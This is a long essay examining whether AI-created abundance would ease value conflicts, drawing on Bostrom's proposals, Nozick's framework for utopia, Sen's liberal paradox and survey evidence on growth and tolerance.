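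Suppose humane farming costs an extra $500 per person per year, and the planner would give up at most 1% of people's income to spare the animals. She acts when average income reaches $50,000. A planner who would give up only 0.1% acts only when it reaches $500,000.

This depends on the cost being a fixed sum. If people eat more meat as they get richer, so that humane farming always costs 2% of their income, neither planner ever acts. Growth has looked more like this so far. In the Forethought essay *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill note that factory farming did not exist in 1900 and that by 2025 factory farms were killing over 70 billion land animals a year. But people can only eat so much chicken, so the cost should eventually level off. Bostrom and colleagues also expect good meat substitutes to remove the conflict, but then cheaper technology would save the hens even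 if the planner barely cared about them.

For greater wealth to lead a ruler to fund something she cares about only faintly, her other wants also have to level off. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* applies its example of private simulations and a shared good to a single ruler who controls $100 trillion. She spends $400 on basic needs, the rest on simulations of herself, and nothing on the shared good, which she cares about only faintly. Making her richer would not help, because she would always rather spend another dollar on simulations. So a concern above zero is not always enough. She must also prefer spending the next dollar on it to spending that dollar on anything else.

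Slight concern for a shared good also achieves more when one decision binds everybody, as a planner's does, than when people each decide how to spend their own money. If ten billion people with the ruler's tastes divide the $100 trillion equally, they too spend nothing on the shared good unless they can bind one another to contribute, for instance by voting for a tax. With such a tax, they put $99 trillion into it.

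### Why anyone would give it

Bostrom and colleagues offer three grounds for epsilon-magnanimity, and each would persuade different people.

One argument is that many people alive now would prefer such a future, especially those whose modest wants currently go unmet for lack of money. This is a good reason to expect support for a guarantee today, but it would not sway a ruler who no longer needed anyone's support.

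Another reason is moral uncertainty. Suppose the people in charge think there is a 5% chance that the suffering of wild birds matters a great deal. If relieving it would cost them a trivial sum, they have good reason to pay. Bostrom has elsewhere proposed imagining one's moral views as parties in a parliament, with seats in proportion to how likely each view is to be true. A party with few seats can still win something that takes almost nothing from the others. But this argument doesn't apply to a zealot who is sure that his rivals' projects are worthless, because he gives their views no seats.

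The remaining reason is generosity. Powerful people may want to be charitable, think they ought to be, or at least wish "to not be a complete jerk".

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn also argue for sharing on grounds of fairness. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI still bears part of the risk that it destroys everyone, so they think she is entitled to part of the benefit if it goes well. They favour sharing as insurance too, since nobody yet knows who will come out ahead. The fairness argument gives the girl a stronger claim than charity would, but it applies to people rather than values. It would entitle her to an income, but it wouldn't entitle anyone to a new cathedral or the rescue of a language.

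Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn see two ways to bring about such a future. Either many people with different values each keep some influence, or one extremely powerful actor happens to be generous. The first looks much safer, because each value's supporters can then fund it themselves, and nobody has to be generous towards a project they find pointless.

### Values that have enemies

Bostrom and colleagues reserve the small share only for satiable values that at least a few people hold and that face "no direct opposition", which means money has to be the only obstacle to satisfying them.

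Many real disputes meet this condition. A town may argue about whether to restore its old theatre or mend its roads, and a health service may have to choose between research on a rare disease and research on a common one. With enough money, each could do both, and hardly anyone would object.

Disputes over basic income and foreign aid are mostly about cost, although some people think it is wrong to pay adults who could work, and some think aid props up bad governments. Factory farming is a similar case to the extent that its defenders just want cheap meat. But a rancher who wants his grandchildren to raise cattle is defending a way of life, and a perfect substitute for beef would make things worse for him.

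One of the paper's examples is doubtful. In a footnote, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a very rich society could relieve wild animals' hardship and bring them more joy. Many conservationists would object even if this intervention were free, because they want nature left alone.

Other disputes clearly fail the test. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* notes in a footnote that most rich countries criminalise distributing MDMA and psychedelics, which a minority values highly and which arguably do society little harm. That minority isn't asking for money, and neither were the Mormons who practised polygamy in the nineteenth century. The US government put heavy pressure on their church to give it up, and in 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against it. A country a thousand times richer could have applied the same pressure. The abortion dispute also fails the test,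 because opponents object to the act and not to its cost.

The condition therefore leaves out minorities with enemies, who most need protection. But it is hard to see how Bostrom and colleagues could drop it without asking people to fund things they consider abominable.

They are also inconsistent about how strict this condition is. Their argument requires "no direct opposition", but their final recommendation covers values to which there is "little objection" apart from cost. If a single objector can disqualify a project, almost nothing will qualify, and anyone who doesn't want to pay can claim to object on principle. If a little opposition is allowed, somebody has to decide how much, which requires the kind of political argument that abundance was supposed to make less necessary.

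### What billionaires give now

Today's billionaires offer a rough test of whether very rich people would give the small share. Moorhouse and MacAskill use them in the Forethought essay to examine a more ambitious idea, that abundance will make people broadly altruistic. On this view, people's desires for themselves level off faster than their desire to do good, so people who are rich enough would spend nearly every additional pound on others.

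Moorhouse and MacAskill put billionaires' total wealth at about $16 trillion. At a real return of 5%, that could yield $800 billion a year without touching the capital. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of this potential income. That is a rough estimate, based on another estimate that people with more than $30 million gave $190 billion in 2022. Moorhouse and MacAskill attribute about a quarter of that giving to billionaires because billionaires hold about a quarter of the group's wealth.

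Newer figures are similar. The wealth-data firm Altrata (2026) counted 3,795 billionaires in 2025, with $15.1 trillion between them. Their wealth had grown by 12.8% in a year, or about $1.7 trillion, which is more than thirty times what Moorhouse and MacAskill think they give. Fortune (2025) reported that only nine of the 256 signers of the Giving Pledge, a public promise to give away most of one's fortune, had followed through.

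This is weak evidence for broad altruism. Another million dollars can add very little to a billionaire's comfort, so if satisfied wants turned people into philanthropists, we would expect billionaires to give away most of what they receive. Moorhouse and MacAskill find very little correlation today between how rich people are and what proportion they give, and think the correlation may even be negative within rich countries. The 6% may understate billionaires' generosity, since they reinvest most of their income and may give some of it away later. Fore (2026), in *Even as Elon Musk calls philanthropy ‘very hard’*, reports that American charitable bequests rose by nearly 17% in 2025. Moorhouse and MacAskill also guess that giving makes up 20–50% of what billionaires spend. Still, by reinvesting most of their income, billionaires act as though they have uses for money besides helping others.

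Epsilon-magnanimity requires much less, and 6% is well above zero. But an average can be well above zero even when many of the individual figures are zero. *Bill Gates was a top 3 philanthropist last year* (Campbell, Schmitz and McDougle, 2026) discusses the 50 Americans and couples who gave or pledged most in 2025. Only 19 of them were among the country's 400 richest people. Their biggest gifts went to universities, hospitals, medical research, foundations and charitable savings accounts. The US government had just cut off funding for its foreign aid agency, but Campbell could find only one couple on the list who clearly made foreign aid a high priority in their giving. Donors like these can give a great deal in total and still give nothing to many easily satisfied values.

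The total would also fall short. Bostrom and colleagues defend their 5% by saying that the ten richest Americans already give at twice that rate, but this compares a share of a few people's money with a share of everybody's. Billionaires' gifts of fifty billion dollars a year are about 0.06% of world output in 2017. If those gifts grew a thousandfold along with everything else, and billionaires divided the money equally among 7.6 billion people, each person would get about $6,600 a year. That would transform the lives of the poorest, but it is only a sixth of the promised $40,000, and the rest would have to come from taxes.

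Philanthropy could cover the whole sum if the owners of AI came to receive nearly all the world's income and still gave away 6% of it. Bostrom and colleagues raise the possibility that advanced AI could shift much more income from workers to owners, though they don't claim that wealth is likely to become more concentrated. Everyone else would then depend on gifts that the owners could stop. For example, Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that the seven founders of the AI company Anthropic say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion when the company went public. This is more than twice what Moorhouse and MacAskill think all billionaires give in a year. But Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable. Its value also rises and falls with the share price.

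### Copied minds

All these calculations assume a fixed population. Bostrom and colleagues think that may be a mistake, because a conscious computer program with moral claims like ours could copy itself as easily as any other software. Ten doublings multiply a population by 1,024, which is enough to absorb a thousandfold gain. A $40,000 income divided among 1,024 people is about $39 each.

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) apply this to a universal basic income. If digital minds have as strong a claim to it as humans do, and they multiply quickly, an equal payment soon falls below what a human needs to survive. Dividing the money by how much each recipient would benefit would be worse for humans, because the amount that keeps a person alive for a day might keep a digital mind going for a year.

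Digital minds would probably need few resources, but this only delays the problem. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy one human uses in a month could run ten digital minds for a year. On that assumption, one human's energy use would support 120 of them, and seven more doublings of their number would use up that advantage. Having the copies earn their own living would also help only for a while, because somebody has a reason to keep making new minds until wages fall to the cost of running one.

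How soon this could happen is very uncertain. Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts for *Futures with Digital Minds*, and the median estimates suggested that digital minds could have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans within five years of the first one. Starting from a single mind, that means doubling every two months. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are likely or important. A billion newcomers would only reduce the $40,000 to about $35,000. The danger is that the doubling could continue. At the same pace, another thirteen doublings would take a little over two years.

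The obvious reply is to regulate reproduction. Shulman and Bostrom ask what we would do if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. We would surely restrict it, perhaps by requiring parents to post a bond that covered the child's needs or by issuing a limited number of permits. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that anyone who creates a mind should first set aside enough money to support it, with some exceptions so long as the population grows no faster than the economy. Newcomers would then have their own support and would not reduce the original $40,000.

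This would probably work if everyone accepted it, but population rules are the kind of thing people oppose on principle. Someone who believes that God wants him to have as many children as possible would object to a permit system even if the permits were free, and a digital mind that wants a thousand descendants may feel the same way. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that such limits would violate reproductive liberty if imposed on humans. The rules would also have to apply nearly everywhere, because a single country that allowed unlimited copying could produce enough new claimants to overwhelm the rest.

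Shulman and Bostrom think a deal could nevertheless be very attractive to both sides. They consider giving 99.99% of all resources to digital minds that turn resources into welfare extremely efficiently, and 0.01% to humans. Someone who wants as much total welfare as possible would lose almost nothing, and humans might still get 90% or more of what they want. This requires far more wealth than Drexler's example. After a thousandfold gain, 0.01% would be only a tenth of what humanity has now, and output would have to grow at least 24,000 times for that share to give every human a $40,000 income. Shulman and Bostrom have in mind the resources of other stars.

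They think making such a deal last is harder than designing one. If copies can vote, they can repeal the rules that limit copying. One remedy is to make each mind share its vote with its copies. Another is to build digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement, although Shulman and Bostrom worry that engineering people's consent may be wrong. People would have to agree on any remedy before the copying began, because after ten doublings humans would have fewer than one vote in a thousand.

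## Many communities under one set of rules: Nozick and Sen

A group with its own money still has to live under rules it shares with everyone else. Even if a convent and a nudist colony both had generous budgets, the nuns might still want the colony closed. In the last chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick tries to describe rules that both groups could accept. His framework for utopia doesn't assume abundance, so we can ask what abundance would add to it.

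Most of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* defends a minimal state, which only protects people from force, theft and fraud and enforces contracts. Nozick concedes in the preface that such a state "may seem pale and unexciting". He answers that people living under it could try almost every other utopia for themselves.

Nozick begins with a thought experiment, which Ralf Bader sets out in *The framework for utopia*. Suppose anyone could create a world, inhabitants included, by imagining it, and the inhabitants could do the same. People who can imagine a better world leave for it. A world is stable if none of its members can imagine another stable world where they would rather live. Nozick counts a stable world as a utopia because it is the best one its members can imagine by their own standards. Nobody can stipulate what the inhabitants want, so a man who wants to be king has to offer his subjects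 enough to make them stay. Because people's tastes differ, they would end up in many different worlds.

In real life, communities take the place of the imagined worlds. Anyone may start one, and nobody may force others to join or remain. The Fraser Institute's *A Framework for Utopia* (2023), a short guide to the chapter, gives as examples a kibbutz, a town built around one form of worship, and the Amish, who do without electricity. The framework is laissez-faire, but Nozick thought that perhaps none of the communities inside it would choose to be. He lists Elizabeth Taylor, Bertrand Russell, Frank Sinatra, the Buddha and dozens of others, and asks whether one kind of life could be best for all of them.

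Nozick claims that the framework is compatible with "almost all particular utopian visions". The exceptions are visions that depend on force. He distinguishes people content to live by their own ideal, missionaries who want everyone else to adopt it voluntarily, and imperialists who would force everyone else to adopt it.

### Paying to leave

Founding a real community costs a great deal, and so does moving to one. Bader points out that this weakens the comparison with imagined worlds. If a woman stays in her village because she can't afford the bus fare and a deposit on a flat, her staying isn't evidence that she accepts it, as it would be if she stayed because the village suited her. Abundance would make staying much better evidence of consent.

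Abundance would also pay for new communities. If 5,000 people wanted a town where every shop shuts on Sundays, the $40,000 basic income that Bostrom and colleagues describe, funded by 5% of world output, would give them a combined $200 million a year. The same share of world output in 2017 would have given them about $3 million to $4 million. They would also depend less on the majority, because a minority that can pay for its own school doesn't have to win a vote on the education budget.

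But a new town also needs land, which money can't always buy. Ramsahoye (2026) notes in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia* that states own the vast majority of land and restrict movement between them, so people who want to start a new kind of society have almost nowhere to do it. A country that became a thousand times richer might still refuse to give up a province. Building at sea or in space would eventually provide more room, but it wouldn't satisfy people who want to live by their own rules in a particular place, such as Jerusalem.

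Leaving can also be hard for reasons other than money. A man who leaves a strict sect may lose his parents and all his friends, and a child doesn't choose where to be born. Some communities may also turn against the framework if more people can afford to leave. If a traditional village keeps its young people partly because they can't afford the city, a large income for everyone could empty it within a generation. The elders would have good reason to oppose free exit because people could use it. *Mapping Positive Visions* raises a broader version of this worry, that a few successful ways of life could crowd out the rest even without coercion.

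### Meta-utopia and viatopia

Several proposals in the recent AI literature descend from Nozick's idea. *Mapping Positive Visions* groups some of them as "liberal pluralist futures". Their central principle is that nobody, however wise or well-meaning, may impose values on others, not even a superintelligent AI that is sure it has found the right ones. The right to leave is supposed to protect everyone.

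The survey separates the liberal pluralists, who say which rules ought to govern people, from visions such as Drexler's, which predict that people will cooperate because abundance gives them an incentive to. The two fit together well, but the liberal pluralists face an extra enforcement problem. People who benefit from cooperating have their own reasons to continue, whereas a right to leave needs courts or treaties strong enough to restrain whoever wants to keep people in, and nobody can be allowed to opt out of that authority. Communities would have to agree on who controls it, and greater wealth doesn't create a second top authority for those who lose that contest to run.

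The rules may also have to become more extensive. A community could create digital minds that never want to leave, however badly their lives go, so their right to leave would not protect them. To prevent that, the common authority would have to regulate what kinds of minds anyone may create. Some communities would surely see this as interference in their most intimate affairs.

Ramsahoye uses Nozick's term "meta-utopia" for a world of many utopias. He thinks the idea is close to a consensus among people who write about AI alignment, progress and effective altruism, though they are a small and fairly like-minded group. He argues that even cultures that want to convert or conquer everyone might accept meta-utopia as a bargain, since a secure region of their own is better than nothing. But they might be lying, and even if they were sincere, they would have to live with wanting to take over the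 world and being unable to. If defences against them failed, he thinks the others might have to exclude or even eliminate them. Such a bargain may be prudent, but cultures that accept it for this reason haven't endorsed pluralism.

MacAskill asks people to agree on less. In Forethought's *Viatopia*, he describes "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". He compares such a society to a teenager who has no idea what to do with her life but knows that a good education will keep her options open. It would leave the choice of a final destination until later, and meanwhile avoid catastrophe, keep many futures possible and arrange its debates so that better arguments win over time.

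A temporary arrangement should be easier to accept than a permanent one, because people who dislike it can hope to win the argument eventually. But it appeals much less to people who think they already know the answer. A preacher who believes that unbelievers go to hell will think that souls are being lost throughout a century of open-minded reflection, and he won't necessarily agree with his opponents about which arguments are better. Making him richer doesn't make the wait any shorter. MacAskill, who counts material abundance as useful to any society, leaves open whether to pursue it as fast as possible or to slow down and invest in wisdom and security first.

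In *Viatopia and Buy-In*, Arel (2025) is more optimistic. He says most people are "satisficers", who are content once they have met their core needs and desires, and that advanced AI should make it easy to keep them "far beyond satisfied". This is plausible for what people want in their own lives, but someone can be happy with a small house and an old car and still care intensely about whether abortion is legal.

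### Two readers and one book

The economist Amartya Sen showed that this last kind of preference causes trouble even for very modest liberal rules. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), he considers methods for ranking outcomes for a society on the basis of its members' preferences. He proves that no method can meet all of these conditions and always leave an outcome that no other outcome beats:

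- **Unrestricted preferences:** the method works whatever people happen to want.
- **The Pareto principle:** if everyone prefers one outcome to another, society ranks it higher.
- **Minimal liberty:** at least two people each have some personal choice, such as what to read, on which their own preference decides the social ranking.

Sen's example has two people, called Prude and Lewd, and one copy of a racy novel. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, because he wants to shock him. Lewd's second choice is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it, which he thinks would be a waste.

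If Lewd isn't reading, whether Prude reads is Prude's business. He prefers not to, so "nobody reads" ranks above "Prude reads". If Prude isn't reading, whether Lewd reads is Lewd's business, and he prefers to, so "Lewd reads" ranks above "nobody reads". But both prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so the Pareto principle ranks "Prude reads" above "Lewd reads". The ranking is therefore circular, and whichever outcome society picks, another ranks above it.

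The trouble would remain even if copies were abundant. Suppose the publisher prints a billion more and gives them away. This adds a fourth possibility, that both men read the book, which Lewd likes best and Prude likes least.

| Who reads | Prude's ranking | Lewd's ranking | What beats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1st | 4th | Lewd alone, by Lewd's liberty |
| Prude alone | 2nd | 2nd | Nobody, by Prude's liberty |
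| Lewd alone | 3rd | 3rd | Prude alone, by the Pareto principle |
| Both | 4th | 1st | Lewd alone, by Prude's liberty |

Every outcome still ranks below another. If each man does as he likes, Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't, although both would prefer that Prude read it and Lewd didn't. More copies don't change this, because the conflict comes from each man caring about what the other reads, rather than from a shortage.

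This matters for the abundance argument because its supporters usually promise both that people will be free to live as they choose and that society will adopt changes that make everyone better off. Sen shows that nobody can guarantee both for every set of preferences people might have. Describing freedom as the absence of domination, as the liberal pluralists do, probably doesn't help. List (2004), in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican*, argues that the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom is formally very similar to Sen's condition and faces a version of the same paradox.

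### Selling the right to read

One reply is that Prude and Lewd should make a deal in which Prude reads the book and Lewd does not, an outcome both prefer. A passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) presents the example this way, with Lewd keener to corrupt Prude than to enjoy his own corruption. People often trade away freedoms, for instance by signing a confidentiality agreement. If both men sign willingly, it is hard to see who has been wronged.

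But the deal is hard to keep. Once Prude is alone with the novel, he has an incentive to leave it shut, and Lewd has an incentive to find another copy. Free copies make it easier for Lewd to cheat. To enforce the deal, somebody would have to monitor what both men read at home, and a society that did this for every such contract wouldn't be very liberal.

The deal also requires that Prude would rather read the book himself than let Lewd read it. Most people who object to others' conduct have no such preference. Someone who wants shops shut on Sundays, for example, wouldn't rather do his neighbours' Sunday shopping himself than let them do it. If Prude would rather put up with Lewd's reading than read the book himself, the paradox disappears, because no outcome is better for both men than Lewd reading alone. But Prude still wants a ban, and he can offer Lewd only money in return for not reading.

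Whether a payment can settle the dispute depends on how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. Suppose Lewd's reading bothers Prude as much as losing 1% of his income would. With logarithmic utility, a payment of about 1% of Prude's income makes up for it, whether he earns £20,000 or £20 million. The most Lewd would pay to keep reading also rises in proportion to his own income. If both men become a thousand times richer and feel as strongly about the book as before, they still can't make a deal that they couldn't make when they were poor.

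If wants are satiable, people become harder to compensate as they get richer. Suppose Prude's satisfaction is x/(x + 1), where x is his resources, and the reading lowers it by 0.1. When he has one unit of resources his satisfaction is 0.5, and another half a unit raises it to 0.6, which compensates him. When he has 1,000 units he is already at 0.999, and no sum of money can give him another 0.1, because the scale stops at 1. So if wants level off quickly, abundance makes people easier to satisfy about the division of wealth but harder to compensate for anything else, even before we count those who refuse payment on principle.

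AI might also help people make deals by making bargaining cheaper, a benefit that would exist even if nobody were richer. *Mapping Positive Visions* describes AI agents that find trading partners and negotiate for people at very low cost. These agents could discover deals that nobody would otherwise have had time to look for.

### Ignoring what people think of each other

Another reply is to stop counting preferences about others' conduct. Prude's opinion of what Lewd reads would carry no weight, and the circle would disappear.

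Bader defends this move by arguing that a utopia has to be best for everyone in it, so it can only rest on preferences that everyone could satisfy together. Preferences about one's own community pass this test, but preferences about other people's communities don't, because a Catholic who wants the whole world to be Catholic and a Muslim who wants it to be Muslim can't both succeed. The argument doesn't require judging the imperialist's wishes to be wicked, and he can still found a community run as he thinks right, as long as he doesn't force anyone into it.

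That is a good argument for the framework's fairness, but making it means giving up the claim that nearly everyone would accept the framework. People who object to others' conduct will still object even if their objections are left out of the calculation. Bader acknowledges that missionaries won't be fully satisfied while others disagree with them, and that imperialists will oppose the framework. The framework is meant to let everyone have the community they like best, but a person can have that and still want very different rules for the world.

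It is also hard to say which preferences are about one's own life. A vegetarian village may object to the slaughterhouse in the next valley. Its neighbours will call this meddling, but the villagers will reply that the slaughterhouse affects the pigs. Opponents of abortion make the same kind of reply. Ignoring such objections would build a view of who counts into the framework, and accommodating them would make it much less thin. The proviso from Bostrom and colleagues avoids the question by reserving the small share for values without direct opposition, which excludes these cases.

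According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Nozick still held in 2001 that a society should use coercion to enforce only an "ethics of respect", made up of negative rights. To someone who believes the state has a duty to protect the faith, this is a rival doctrine enforced by police, even if liberals may find it minimal.

### High walls

Perhaps Prude would mind less if he never found out what Lewd was reading. Rich communities could live far apart and filter what they hear about one another, until nobody noticed how the others lived.

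This would help people who mainly object to being exposed to something. If the Sunday man hates the traffic and the crowds, a quiet town of his own solves his problem, and abundance can help pay for it. But if he believes that trading on Sunday breaks God's law, he will object to the shops in the next country too. He knows about them without seeing them, unless someone deceives him, and he would be unlikely to agree to that in advance.

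Separation also undermines the freedom to leave. In a section of Ramsahoye's article, Aaron Aggarwal describes what he calls the symmetry problem. A community that closes its borders and filters its news to protect its culture also traps its members and keeps out ideas that might lead them to question it. Members can't sensibly choose to leave for places they have never heard of. But reopening the borders lets aggressive cultures back in. Aggarwal thinks a workable compromise depends on whether communities can build selective defences, and he regards that as an open question.

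Ramsahoye cites the British ban on sati, the Hindu practice of burning widows, as a case of outsiders ending a moral catastrophe that isolation had protected. Complete separation would keep people from being upset by such practices, but it would also keep anyone from coming to help. He therefore wants non-interference to depend on minimum liberal standards, especially freedom to enter and leave. This condition seems right, but it gives illiberal communities another reason to reject the framework.

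### Everyone's second choice

A more modest hope is that people will tolerate the thin rules without liking them. Prude would most like to ban the book, and suppose Lewd would most like to make it compulsory reading in schools. Each would rather leave the choice to individuals than let the other win. So freedom can be both men's second choice, and they may settle for it if neither is confident of winning.

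Abundance can strengthen this kind of truce if fighting would destroy the abundance. Suppose Prude prefers a ban to freedom by one unit of logarithmic utility, as much as he would gain from becoming 2.7 times richer, and prefers freedom to compulsory reading by the same amount. If fighting destroys nothing, he should fight whenever he has more than a 50% chance of winning, however rich he is. But if any fight, won or lost, forfeits the expansion, he needs a 70% chance of winning when the expansion is 50%. With a thousandfold expansion, he shouldn't fight even if he is sure to win.

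A zealot is harder to deter. If the stakes are ten units instead of one, the required chance of winning rises only from 52% to 85%. That effect is still substantial, and it is the best reason to think abundance could help people with incompatible moralities live together. But the effect depends on the contest being ruinous, as a civil war over religion can be. A referendum on Sunday trading usually won't wreck an economy, so Prude can keep campaigning for a ban without risking his fortune, and he will have more money to spend on it.

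### What people say they want

Nobody appears to have polled people directly on whether they would accept a world of many communities with different ways of life. The nearest evidence is about what sort of society they would like. *Profiles of an Ideal Society* studied ordinary people's utopias in Australia, China, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most participants favoured one of four visions: modern and green, primitivist, futurist, or religious. All four appeared across the countries, though in different proportions.

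A supporter of Nozick could find this encouraging, since four broad types of community might suit a majority. But the result doesn't show whether someone whose utopia is primitivist wants to live in a village without machines or wants the whole planet to be free of them, and Nozick's framework can provide only the village. In the Future of Life Institute's *Superintelligence survey*, people choose among twelve futures with and without superintelligence, but anyone can fill it in online, so it is a poor guide to what the public would accept.

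The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* asked people around the world what they want from AI-created wealth, including whether they would prefer a society with guaranteed jobs or one with a guaranteed income. Jobs won clearly in Africa, Asia, Europe and South America, and led by 47.2% to 40.8% in North America. Some of the reasons concerned respondents' own lives. For example, 60% agreed that work is part of "my purpose in life". A community that offers jobs to those who want them could satisfy people who prefer jobs for such reasons.

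Another statement drew 59% agreement: "I don't think a society without work/jobs is good." The person who wrote it worried about crime and drug problems. Someone who thinks this way may want his neighbours to work as well, and he fears giving them larger incomes so that they needn't.

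## What happened to value conflict as countries grew rich

Answers about imaginary societies are weak evidence of how people would behave in a much richer one. How people behaved as their own countries grew richer is better evidence, although that growth was far smaller than anything Drexler has in mind. Benjamin Friedman (2007), in *Capitalism, economic growth & democracy*, notes that American income per head had risen fourfold since its peak before the Depression. That is two doublings, whereas a thousandfold gain takes ten. Still, if abundance makes it easier to reconcile people with opposed values, two doublings should have had some effect.

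Growth could have affected value conflict in three ways. People might be more tolerant the richer they are, in which case AI could do a great deal of good. They might be tolerant only while they are getting richer, so that the effect wears off when growth stops. Or they might stop fighting about money and fight about religion, nationality and sex instead.

### Getting ahead of one's parents

Friedman made the best-known case for optimism in *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2006). He argues that when living standards rise for most citizens, a society usually becomes more tolerant of minorities, more generous to the poor and more democratic. When living standards stagnate, it makes little progress and often goes backwards.

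His explanation is that people judge how well off they are by comparing themselves with their own past and with the people around them, and that doing well on one comparison partly makes up for doing badly on the other. A plumber who lives much better than his parents did can put up with his neighbour's new car, and he has less reason to want immigrants kept out. If his income stops rising, he has only the neighbour to compare himself with.

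Friedman thinks the rate of growth matters more than the level of wealth. He cites Adam Smith's observation that people get used to any permanent situation, and he warns that a rich country can become intolerant once enough of its citizens feel they are no longer getting ahead.

Much of Friedman's evidence comes from American attitudes to immigrants. Anti-immigrant violence broke out in the 1850s and largely disappeared in the industrial boom after the Civil War, but hostility returned during the farm depression of the 1880s and 1890s. Congress severely restricted immigration in 1921 and 1924, after two downturns, and reformed the system in 1965, during a long expansion. From the early 1970s to the early 1990s, the median family's income barely outpaced inflation. Friedman thinks this stagnation helps explain why hostility to immigrants revived, why voters turned against affirmative action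 and why armed militias flourished.

Friedman acknowledges large exceptions. The Depression helped bring the Nazis to power in Germany, where they had won only 2.8% of the vote in 1928, but in the United States it led to a more open society and a stronger democracy. He suggests that hardship was so widespread there that Americans felt they were all "in the same sinking ship". This may be right, but the same could be said of any slump that turned out well, so the theory is hard to refute. He also predicted that China would probably move towards democracy if it kept growing at its recent pace of 7% a year per head. China's growth has since slowed, but the country is much richer than in 2007 and is still a one-party state.

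### Whose gain is whose loss

Friedman chose his episodes with the theory in mind, so data on individuals are helpful. Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, surveyed about 20,400 US residents between 2020 and 2023. They asked people to rate the statement that ethnic groups generally get richer at one another's expense, along with three similar statements about citizens and non-citizens, trading partners, and income classes. People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others, so the economists combined the answers into an index from 0 to 1, on which the average American scored 0.51.

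Respondents also rated the income of their current household, and of the households in which they, their father and their father's father grew up, on a five-step scale from far below average to far above it. The index was about 0.02 lower, or a tenth of a standard deviation, for each step a family had climbed between the parents' generation and the respondent's. Climbs in earlier generations mattered about as much. Falling down the scale made no clear difference, which fits poorly with Friedman's view that people become less generous when they lose ground.

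These self-reports could mislead, because people who see the world as a struggle may also remember their family's history as one. Chinoy and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using the occupations of respondents and their ancestors, and again found that upward mobility was associated with less zero-sum thinking. The larger problem for the abundance argument is that the scale measures a family's position relative to others, so nobody would move up it if everyone became a thousand times richer.

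Growth itself is more relevant, and the best evidence on it comes from the World Values Survey, an international survey run since 1981 that includes one question about zero-sum thinking. Chinoy and colleagues used answers from about 91,000 people to compare respondents' outlook with their country's average growth during their first 20 years of life, adjusting for age, year of birth and differences between countries. People who grew up during faster growth were less zero-sum, but only slightly. Each extra percentage point of annual growth lowered the score by about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, so growing up with 5% growth instead of 1% would lower it by only 0.015.

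A thousandfold expansion over 20 years would require growth of about 41% a year. If the same linear relationship held at that rate, a child raised during the expansion would score about 0.15 lower, a substantial difference. But nearly all the data come from countries that grew at most slightly faster than a tenth of that rate, so the estimate is not very reliable.

Even if the effect is real, people who think in less zero-sum terms don't necessarily have fewer conflicts over values. All four of the American statements are about money. Someone can believe that trade makes both countries richer and that immigrants make everyone richer, and still want abortion banned. The index covers disputes that more resources can ease, but not disputes between people with conflicting aims.

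People who think in more zero-sum terms also tend to be more supportive of redistribution, affirmative action and limits on immigration. A generation raised in plenty might therefore be friendlier to foreigners but less inclined to tax the owners of AI, which could make a settlement harder. Friedman insists that growth improves a society only if most people share in it, so the attitudes that growth encourages might weaken support for sharing it. This is speculative, since people may also support redistribution because it costs them so little, as Bostrom and colleagues hope.

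Zero-sum attitudes can also last a very long time. Americans raised in counties where enslaved people made up a larger share of the population in 1860 still tend to think in more zero-sum terms, even after allowing for race, state and whether their own ancestors were enslaved. This suggests Drexler was right to concede that the effects of past competition for resources would persist after it ended. Chinoy and colleagues point out that people may go on thinking in zero-sum terms when their situation is no longer zero-sum.

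### Values moving apart

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart offered a different reason for optimism. He thought that people who grow up poor and insecure value obedience and material safety, while those who grow up secure care more about self-expression and personal freedom. As Financial Advisor's *What's Driving Populism?* describes the theory, values shift between generations as young people become richer, better educated and more secure. Unlike Friedman, Inglehart thought the level of wealth was important. If he is right, a country that has been rich for long enough should be tolerant even in a recession.

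In the World Values Survey, national values diverged as countries got richer, although the simplest version of this theory would predict convergence. The survey included the same 40 questions about values in all seven rounds between 1981 and 2022, and the 76 countries that took part more than once moved apart on 27 of them. The divergence was greatest on personal freedom and obedience. The spread between countries' average answers grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61% on euthanasia, and 42% on whether children should learn obedience.

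In Australia, for example, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18%, while in Pakistan it rose from 32% to 49%. Some of the global change could reflect which countries took part in each survey round. But 33 countries that took part in all three decades also diverged between the 1990s and the 2000s, with no significant change in the 2010s.

Differences in wealth explain part of this pattern. Rich countries tend to have values similar to those of other rich countries, as Inglehart would expect. However, wealth is associated with distinctive values in Europe but has no clear relation to them in Asia or Africa. Canada and Hong Kong both had incomes of about $25,000 per head in 2000 and about $50,000 by 2020. Canadians' average rating of how justifiable homosexuality is, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.49 to 0.74, and Hong Kong's rose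 from 0.29 to 0.44. Both became more tolerant, but the gap between them grew by half.

Values can diverge without causing conflict. Canadians and Pakistanis can disagree about divorce for centuries without needing a common rule, and a thin framework is meant to let people differ. Within countries, disagreement about values has risen in some places and fallen in others, with no general trend.

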